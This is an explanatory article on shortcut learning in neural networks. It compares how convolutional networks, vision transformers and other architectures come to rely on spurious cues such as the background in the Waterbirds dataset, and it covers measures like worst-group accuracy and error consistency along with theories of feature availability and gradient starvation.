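# Spurious correlations and dataset shortcuts learned alike by different neural network architectures

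## What a shortcut is and how different architectures can share one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the data a system learned from, and in test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. If most photographs of cows in a collection show pasture, a program can recognize cows well by detecting grass, but it will then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Neural networks, the layered functions with adjustable weights behind most current AI, readily learn such shortcuts. Networks with quite different designs often learn the same one from the same data.

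Shortcuts are usually studied in classification, where a model learns to assign a label ("cow") to an input (a photograph) from a training set of inputs with their correct labels. The core feature is the property that defines the label, here the cow itself. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between the label and some other cue that does not follow from what defines the label. A conflicting example is one in which the shortcut and the core feature point to different labels, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach.

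Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the general account on which much later work builds. Researchers already knew many failures of this kind, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces). Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were one phenomenon and that animals show it too, as when rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. They classify decision rules by the data on which each one works. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut rule also works on new examples from the same source, but not on examples from a changed source. The intended rule works on all of them. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which deals with image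 collections where some classes have few examples, takes its definition of shortcut learning from this account.

Later authors defined the terms more precisely, but they do not all agree. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) call an input feature relevant if the intended solution to the task relies on it. Any correlation between a non-relevant feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter, so it can hold in every training example and still be spurious. Here they disagree with Ye and colleagues (2024), who require the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label in *The Clever Hans Mirage*. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe that most authors treat "spurious"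 and "shortcut" as near-synonyms and apply both words to the feature itself.

Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. For someone sorting bird photographs by habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird is a distraction. The definition also allows for spurious correlations that don't come from flawed data collection. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so a representative sample contains that correlation. Other correlations arise only from sampling, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear on the waterbird pictures and no others.

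In statistics, "spurious" usually means non-causal, but a non-causal correlation can still be reliable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since the moon influences both, but the correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction. A spurious correlation does harm when a model depends on it and the correlation then stops holding.

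### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that has become a standard illustration, in which they controlled the misleading cue, the background. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection, using the outlines it includes, and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. Oceans and natural lakes served as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. The label depends only on the species. Seabirds such as gulls, puffins and albatrosses count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, they placed 95% of each kind on the matching background and 5% on the other.

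The result is a training set of 4,795 images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, a paper on reducing reliance on shortcuts, list the sizes of all four groups:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
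| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%, and fails only on the 240 conflicting examples. Answering "landbird" every time would give 76.8%, because landbirds are the larger class, so the background provides a good deal of information beyond that imbalance. The bird itself, the core feature, gives the right label in every image because Sagawa and colleagues assigned the labels by species. A network that relies on the background is therefore using the weaker of the two cues available in this dataset.

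### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the rule

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a random part of the data set aside before training. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split leaves the spurious correlation in both parts. Among 1,000 held-out images drawn like the Waterbirds training set, about 50 would be conflicting examples, so the background rule would score about 95%. A classifier that recognizes birds properly but misclassifies one picture in twenty because of blur or an odd pose would also score 95%. Overall accuracy can't distinguish the two classifiers because they differ only in which pictures they get wrong.

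The problem is worse when the cue and the core feature never disagree. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, so it had learned position rather than shape. Shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original images, so no number of test images with the same arrangement could have shown which one the network was using.

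Sagawa and colleagues dealt with this by making the Waterbirds test set different from the training set. Half the test images of each kind of bird have the matching background and half do not, so the background rule scores 50% on this set. But when they report average accuracy, they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set to keep the average comparable with ordinary practice, which brings the background rule back up to 95%. Its failure then shows only in the accuracy of the separate groups, above all in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model does worst.

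Training accuracy can also mislead. A large network can use the background for most images and memorize the 240 exceptions, so that it fits the training set perfectly without learning what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Something similar seems to happen in practice. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way classified every training image correctly, but on new images they were much less accurate for the weakest of the four groups than on average.

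### Network designs and how they learn

A network's architecture is its design: which units connect to which, and which weights they share. Four families appear in research on shortcuts.

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. For an image, the design therefore contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, and the network has to learn any such structure from examples.

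A convolutional network applies small filters across the whole image, with the same weights at each position. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Most experiments use ResNet, a convolutional design that comes in many sizes.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a sequence. In an example from *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022), an image of 384 by 384 pixels becomes a sequence of 576 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, in which every patch can draw on every other patch at once. The network lacks the two assumptions built into convolution. Transformers for text work the same way on words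 or pieces of words.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. It was the usual design for language before transformers replaced it, and it appears in much of the older evidence on text.

Different as they are, these networks usually learn by the same procedure. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization, adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible:

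minimize (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is. Gradient descent adjusts the network in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. Every example counts equally in the average. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a network can greatly lower the average loss while misclassifying them. The formula also doesn't require the network to classify images by the bird rather than the background.

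Many networks are first pretrained on a large general dataset, such as the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet-1k, and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for a specific task. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet on Waterbirds. Pretraining matters when comparing architectures because networks with different architectures may have been pretrained on the same data.

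### Data or architecture

If several of these architectures, trained on the same images, all learn to depend on the background, the cause must lie in the data or in something the architectures share, and replacing one with another will not help much. If they depend on different cues, or if one of them depends on the bird, changing the architecture can remedy the problem.

The data cannot be the whole explanation. Waterbirds offers a perfect predictor, the bird itself, alongside the spurious background, so something in the learner must favour the background. Geirhos and colleagues name four sources of this inductive bias, the tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data: architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method. Most of the networks in these comparisons differ in architecture but have much the same loss and optimization. All four designs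 also contain nonlinear units, which Hermann and colleagues point to as another possible source of the bias. In their experiments on artificial data, linear models showed little bias towards the shortcut, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced one.

Architecture can matter in particular cases. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network for the stars and moons, and they remark in a footnote that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the position shortcut, since its filters respond to a star in the same way anywhere in the image. Elsewhere in the paper they say, more cautiously, that convolution makes position harder to use. This protection is specific to position. Water and forest are textures, which small filters can detect wherever they occur, so there is little reason to expect convolution to keep a network from relying on the background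 in Waterbirds.

Direct comparisons so far have had mixed results. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. When they tested the networks on images where these cues disagreed, all three followed colour almost every time, over ten runs from different random starting weights. The ResNet relied on colour somewhat less and also used size, shape and orientation a little. On photographs of faces, all three depended most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared preferences come from the nature of the cues rather than from the architectures, although the experiment alone cannot rule out a cause in something the networks have in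 common.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer to name one of four shapes, each of which usually appeared with its own texture. When texture and shape agreed, the convolutional network scored 89% and the transformer 100%. When they conflicted, the scores were 6% and 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because both networks were answering by texture. Changing the early training data helped both. On conflicting examples, the convolutional network reached 81% after starting on images with random textures, and the transformer reached 64% after starting on a mixture of images that emphasized structure.

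By contrast, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) reports a consistent ranking. When artificial shortcuts were planted in four datasets of small images, vision transformers relied on them most, fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks least. All three may still have learned the shortcuts, since the ranking only compares how heavily they relied on them. The planted cues were also obvious, and the study did not test natural shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which covers Waterbirds and four other datasets, found both shared and distinct spatial patterns in the groups of images on which ResNets and vision transformers relied on shortcuts.

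In the 2025 comparison, higher learning rates, meaning larger steps in gradient descent, also increased reliance on shortcuts. Two architectures trained at different learning rates may therefore rely on shortcuts to different degrees for reasons unrelated to their architecture.

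## How shared reliance on a shortcut is measured

Showing that a convolutional network and a vision transformer share a shortcut takes more than showing that both do badly on unusual pictures. Researchers look for three kinds of evidence. The weakest is that both models lose accuracy on the same shifted test, where someone has changed or removed the link between the shortcut cue and the label. It is stronger evidence if both models also get the same examples wrong. The strongest is that both respond in the same way when researchers change only the cue.

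### Accuracy on a shifted test

The usual measure here is worst-group accuracy, the one that exposes the background rule in Waterbirds. With g standing for a combination of label and cue, the formula is:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (correct answers in g / images in g)

Two networks with the same low score can have different weaknesses. Suppose both fall from 95% accuracy on ordinary test images to 75% on images of waterbirds pasted onto land backgrounds. One may be following the background, while the other has trouble making out the birds against bamboo. Comparisons of average error have the same limitation. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) compared how accurately networks and people read values off charts. The average error was 2.71 for vision transformers, 1.64 for convolutional networks and 3.16 for people. The transformers' average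 is closer to that of people, but they may still misread different charts than people do.

Accuracy far below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop that stays above chance. With two equally common labels, a network that could get nothing useful from a picture would be right about half the time. If it is right much less often than that, its answers must depend on something in the picture that points to the wrong label. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds that scored 81% on the test set overall and 34% in its worst group. Reversing all its answers in that group would give an accuracy of 66%. A drop from 95% to 60% would be harder to interpret, since more difficult pictures could also cause it.

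When one label is more common, low accuracy can come from a preference for that label rather than from a shortcut. Landbirds are the larger class in Waterbirds, so a network that answered "landbird" whenever in doubt could score below 50% on waterbirds without using the background. Comparing accuracy on waterbirds on land with accuracy on waterbirds on water distinguishes the two causes, because a general preference for "landbird" lowers both, while reliance on the background lowers only the accuracy on land.

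When there are many possible answers, a network can rely heavily on a misleading cue and still beat chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. With sixteen categories, guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A ResNet-50 named the right shape in 18% of the images, but among its answers that matched either the shape or the texture, almost four in five matched the texture. In such a test, it helps to count how many of the wrong answers match the misleading cue.

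### Errors on the same examples

*Beyond accuracy* also introduced error consistency, which measures how much two models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right on 95% of images agree on at least 90% of them even if they never make the same mistake.

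Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two models. If their errors were independent, they would agree whenever both happened to be right or both happened to be wrong:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the models' errors are independent, and a kappa of 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same images. A negative kappa means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

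Take two models that each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose they actually agree on 94 images. Then kappa is (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.81. The counts behind this figure are:

| Out of 100 images | Independent errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 64 | 77 |
| Only model A right | 16 | 3 |
| Only model B right | 16 | 3 |
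| Both models wrong | 4 | 17 |

Two models each get 20 of 100 images wrong, and 17 of these are the same images, where chance would give 4. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as a rate of copying. If model B copies model A's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and is otherwise independent of it, kappa equals that share when the two models are equally accurate. Here it is 81%.

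When two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂, differ, kappa cannot reach 1 because observed agreement can be at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Suppose one model is right on 95% of the images and the other on 75%, and the weaker model fails on every image that the stronger one gets wrong. They agree on 80% of the images and would agree on 72.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.27, even though their errors overlap as much as possible. If one model makes no errors, kappa is 0 however many errors the other makes.

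Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images and accuracies of around 75%, never above 90%, because a very accurate model makes too few errors to compare.

Even a high and precise kappa doesn't identify the cue, because two models may fail on the same pictures when those pictures are blurred or mislabeled. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and compare this with sorting algorithms that return identical lists by different steps. Kappa is more informative about a shortcut when the test has many conflicting examples, since the cue then causes a larger share of the errors.

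Kappa also does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* that mistaking a car for a truck is a different kind of error from mistaking it for a dog. They therefore calculate how each system's errors are distributed over the 240 possible confusions between sixteen categories, and measure the distance between the distributions. Klein and colleagues mention a variant of kappa for language models that also compares the answers themselves.

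### Changing only the cue

Worst-group accuracy and kappa both come from test images that differ from one another in many ways at once. Ghosal and colleagues instead made pairs of images with the same bird in both and a different background. They used the cut-and-paste method of Waterbirds but placed every bird on both kinds of scene, which gave them 11,788 pairs. Their consistency measure can be written as

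consistency = (1/M) · Σ 1[f(x̄ᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ and x̄ᵢ are the two images of pair i, f gives the model's answer, and 1[·] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The sum runs over the M pairs in which the model classifies xᵢ correctly. Despite the similar name, this measure compares one model's answers to two versions of an image, whereas error consistency compares two models on the same images.

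One test swaps the background behind each bird and scores a network by how often its answer stays the same. A network that uses only the bird scores 100%, while one that uses only the background scores 0% because every swap reverses its answer. The networks that Ghosal and colleagues tested scored between 71% and 94%. The score has to be read alongside accuracy, because a network that answers "landbird" to everything would also score 100%.

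Because the bird stays the same, a low score shows that the background affects the answer. It doesn't show that the network associates water with waterbirds, since a bird may be harder to see against one of the two scenes. If the network has learned the shortcut, its answers should mostly change to the label that goes with the new background. For two models to share the shortcut, both must change their answers this way, preferably on the same pairs. Kappa can also help measure this agreement if one counts changed answers instead of errors.

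The drawback is that the experimenter must already suspect a particular cue and be able to alter it cleanly. Error consistency doesn't require this, which is probably one reason the large comparisons of image models rely on it.

### Findings on networks and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. The highest kappa, 0.79, was between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from a different design family. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. On the cue-conflict images, its kappa with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.71. Kappa on the same images was 0.33 between people and about 0.07 between people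 and either network.

The low kappa between people and networks is partly due to their very different accuracies. On these images, people were right about 78% of the time and the ResNet-50 18% of the time, so kappa between them could not have exceeded about 0.12. Kappa between networks was not limited in this way, because their accuracies were similar.

These networks were nearly all convolutional. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, including five vision transformers, and to 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. On sketches, most models made similar errors whatever their architecture or training objective, and people made different ones. Some models trained on far more data were exceptions. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with accompanying text, was one of the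 first models whose errors were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

Their suggested explanation is that models trained on similar data may arrive at similar solutions by exploiting the same shortcuts, which more flexible architectures can exploit too. If so, one architecture trained on two very different datasets should show lower error consistency than two architectures trained on the same dataset. A ResNet-50 should also agree more with a flexible model such as a vision transformer than with a highly constrained convolutional one. They report evidence for both predictions. However, the comparison between datasets is somewhat indirect, because it sets ImageNet against a version in which paintings supply the textures. This changes a cue that networks rely on, but also much else about the images. The result shows that training data strongly affect which errors a model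 makes, but it does not isolate shortcuts as the reason.

When Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to the 2021 results, people still agreed with each other more than with the models. But each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data cannot support most claims that one network is more humanlike than another. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of altered images, gave kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how 45 vision models and ten people group visual elements, found an average kappa of 0.49 between people, with pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. People therefore don't provide a single standard for judging a network.

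The choice of measure can reverse a result. Tuli and colleagues compared vision transformers with a ResNet on images with altered textures. The transformers' errors were closer to people's when measured by kappa, but the ResNet's were closer when the comparison accounted for which wrong category each system chose.

### What spoils comparisons between architectures

It is easy to tune architectures unequally by mistake. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate by trial, and an architecture that gets more trials will usually look better. When Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings on Waterbirds, one small transformer reached a worst-group accuracy 4.7 percentage points higher than Ghosal and colleagues had reported.

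Pretraining causes larger differences. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, one small transformer architecture scored about 39 points higher on worst-group accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) than after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, though the data augmentation also differed somewhat. A fair comparison requires the same pretraining procedure as well as the same data. Zhang and colleagues pretrained all their models on ImageNet-1k, yet two transformers with the same architecture and different training recipes ended up about 8 points apart.

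*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), a study of how models join fragments into outlines, includes a comparison of architectures trained on the same data. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, which is not a significant difference. On a measure of bias towards fragments that line up, they scored 10.1% and 7.8% respectively. That difference (p = 0.016) is not significant at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01, but would be at the more common threshold of 0.05.

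Differences in model size also complicate comparisons between architectures. Ghosal and colleagues compared models with 5.6 million to 211 million parameters, and the larger models in each family mostly did better on Waterbirds. A difference in performance between a small transformer and a large convolutional network could therefore come from size or design. Zhang and colleagues kept all their models between 20 and 30 million parameters.

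Random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples, also change the outcome. A difference of two points between architectures means little if two runs of the same architecture differ by as much. Ghosal and colleagues averaged over three runs, and Zhang and colleagues over sixteen. A sensible baseline for error consistency is the kappa between two runs of one architecture. If two different architectures agree almost as much as that, the change in architecture adds little disagreement beyond what the seeds cause.

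Finally, a model that is more accurate overall tends to have higher worst-group accuracy, even if it relies on the shortcut just as much. Differences in average accuracy also limit kappa, as with the 95% and 75% models. The simplest remedy is to match the models' accuracies. When that is impossible, Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test images so that the reference, such as the human observers, is right on half of them. Under their copying model, kappa then equals the share of copied results, regardless of the other model's accuracy.

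## Why networks pick one predictive feature over another

Some networks rely on the background in Waterbirds even though the bird is more predictive, so how predictive a cue is can't be the only thing that determines whether a network uses it. Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right training label on its own. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input, regardless of how predictive it is. The two properties are hard to separate in photographs, so the researchers generated artificial data in which they could set each one independently.

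### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Each artificial example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z₁ for the shortcut and z₂ for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is therefore a clue to the label, and the predictivity ρ is how often the sign is right:

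ρ = P(sign of z = y) = ½ · (1 + erf(μ/√2))

The error function, erf, gives areas under a bell curve. When μ is 0, the sign is right half the time. A μ of about 1.04 gives a predictivity of 0.85, and about 1.28 gives 0.90.

The network never receives z₁ and z₂ directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions and the amplifications a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Doubling a₁ makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive, much as a larger stretch of water in a photograph might. The second way to change availability is nesting. Here a feature passes through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before it enters the input, so a learner has to undo those layers to recover it.

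The best possible classifier may also use the shortcut to some extent, since the shortcut carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a network goes beyond that:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

To measure reliance, they give the classifier 900 combinations of z₁ and z₂ on an even grid. The score is how closely the classifier's answers follow the sign of z₁ minus how closely they follow the sign of z₂. A score of +1 means the classifier uses only the shortcut, and −1 means it uses only the core feature.

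When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, a fully connected network with eight layers relied more on the one with the larger amplification. When the amplification was large enough, the network relied on the shortcut even though the core feature was more predictive. With a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew with network depth. With equal predictivity and 32 times the amplification, networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than networks with linear ones. This is plausible because a linear network can cancel an amplification exactly by making the corresponding weights smaller, and the optimal classifier for these data gives the same answers whatever the amplification. In the nesting experiment, networks relied on the feature that lay under fewer layers.

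Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern when they turned the two features into pictures. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape represented the value of one feature. A ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew, up to five times the area of the square. With a circle four times as large as the square, the bias remained even when the circle was less predictive. Size could therefore help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

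They then trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird's predictivity was 0.99 and the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflicting examples fell far more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. They got the same result on face photographs, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature. Finally, they kept the background's predictivity fixed and made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background, or removing the background's colour. Each change raised accuracy on conflicting examples.

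This last experiment is the best evidence that availability affects real image classifiers, because it changes the cue's availability without changing its relation to the label. The evidence is imperfect because enlarging the bird makes the bird more available as well as the background less so, and because the training sets were small, with 800 to 1,200 images and only eight species of each kind.

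### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks, to explain why nonlinear units affect which predictive feature a network picks.

1. In a very wide network, training changes each weight so little that the network behaves like a simpler method called kernel regression. Its output for a new input depends on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how far learning about input x′ changes the output for input x.

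2. In a network with linear units, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. The other case uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. There the kernel also depends on the angle between the two inputs, through a curved function. Hermann and colleagues replace that function with a close quadratic approximation, (815/3072)(1 + u)², where u is the cosine of the angle.

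3. They break each kernel into eigenfunctions. These are patterns of output across the inputs that the kernel reproduces up to a constant factor, called the eigenvalue. The linear kernel has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. The approximated ReLU kernel has two, the same linear pattern and a second one that depends on the square of the cosine.

4. The trained network's output is a combination of these eigenfunctions. They multiply the availability of the two features by b₁ and b₂ and work out how well the new output matches the old one. If a change in b₁ disturbs the match more than a change in b₂, the network is more sensitive to feature 1. They write the two sensitivities as ζ₁ and ζ₂, calculated from derivatives of the match.

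5. In the linear network, the two sensitivities are equal for derivatives of every order. In the ReLU network, they are equal up to the eighth order and differ at the ninth:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

Only the bracket with the minus sign can be negative. The direction of the bias is therefore the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

where +1 means a bias towards the more available feature and −1 a bias towards the less available one. When the two features are equally predictive, the expression is always positive, so the more available one wins. When they are not, the ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and class mean, aμ.

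Take a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 (μ₁ ≈ 1.04) and a core feature with predictivity 0.90 (μ₂ ≈ 1.28), and set the core feature's availability to 1:

| Availability of the shortcut | a₁μ₁ | a₂μ₂ | Sign | Greater sensitivity to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.14 | 1.28 | −1 | core feature |
| 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −1 | core feature |
| 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.28 | +1 | shortcut |
| 2.0 | 2.07 | 1.28 | +1 | shortcut |

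Under this rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time overtakes a feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available (1.28/1.04). A background with predictivity 0.95 would need to be about 1.41 times as available as a bird with predictivity 0.99 to overtake it.

These thresholds assume an extremely wide, fully connected network with two layers, and they rely on an approximate kernel. The derivation also assumes that examples spread little around each class mean, which fits the example badly because a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 has class means only about one standard deviation from the boundary between the labels. The formula gives only the direction of the difference, which first appears at the ninth derivative and may be slight near the threshold. Hermann and colleagues used amplification ratios of 32 and 64 in their experiments on network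 design, so 1.24 shouldn't be taken as the point at which a trained network switches from one cue to the other. The theory does account for their findings on nonlinearity, and it shows that a shortcut bias can arise without convolution or attention.

### Features that most of the examples share

A cue can also gain an advantage because most training examples contain it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this case with the same kind of kernel but without assuming a small spread. They model the data as a set of clusters. Most examples fall into clusters defined by the shortcut, such as waterbirds on water, and the conflicting examples form much smaller ones. The network is linear, which makes the mathematics tractable.

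During training on squared error, the remaining error along each eigenfunction shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time, so an eigenfunction with ten times the eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast. Lim and colleagues show that directions towards the centres of large clusters have large eigenvalues, so a linear network learns the shortcut first.

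Learning something first wouldn't matter much if the network corrected the imbalance later. It doesn't fully do so. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight that the fully trained network gives to the direction of cluster k has the size

w = π‖μ‖ / (v + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster holds 95% of the examples and another 5%, both with ‖μ‖ = 1. If v is 0.5, the weights are 0.66 and 0.09, so the large cluster's direction counts about seven times as much. If v is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83, which is nearly equal. The dominance of the majority after training therefore depends on scatter within the clusters. Lim and colleagues criticise Hermann and colleagues on this point, because examples in real datasets are scattered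 and an assumption of small spread hides the effect.

The two analyses seem to disagree about linear networks because they use different methods. Hermann and colleagues, who describe these networks as unbiased, vary how strongly a feature appears in the input and compare the network with an optimal classifier. Lim and colleagues, who describe them as dominated by the shortcut, vary how many examples carry the cue and look at the weights, without subtracting what an optimal classifier would do. Their linear network is the best linear fit to the training distribution. A heavy weight on the majority's cue can be right for that distribution and still fail when the distribution changes.

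Lim and colleagues also examined a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities. They measured availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the leading eigenfunctions of the network's own kernel. The labels that followed the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels, which agrees with the theory. However, they had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so the result doesn't show that availability could have picked out the shortcut in advance. They also acknowledge that a larger ‖μ‖ raises an eigenvalue but lowers the final weight, so the order in which a network learns its features need not match their final influence.

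### Why further training does not add the other feature

Networks often don't learn the core feature, even though it could still reduce the loss on the conflicting examples. Gradient starvation is one explanation. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they found that the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

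For two labels, the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive when the network gives the right answer and grows with its confidence. The size of the example's contribution to the gradient is

1 / (1 + e^m)

An example with m = 0, where the network favors neither class, contributes 0.5. Once the shortcut alone has raised m to 5, the same example contributes about 0.0067, roughly 75 times less. The core feature still predicts the example's label, but the example now has almost no influence on the weights. Only the few conflicting examples still push the network towards the core feature, and a large network can memorize those.

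Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to classify points on a plane that form two interlocking curved shapes, one for each label. When no straight line could separate the shapes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a slight shift allowed a straight line to just separate them, with a margin of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimizer, a different architecture and common regularization methods each failed to restore the curved boundary.

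They also give a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 and r₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dr₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. They prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger and the two features are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in some of the same examples. The proof covers two features, two labels and very wide networks. It doesn't separate the causes that interest Hermann and colleagues, who point out that "strength" here combines predictivity and availability.

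Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, that replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network's confidence from growing so far that easy examples stop contributing to training. In the example with the curved shapes, the network trained this way learned the curved boundary.

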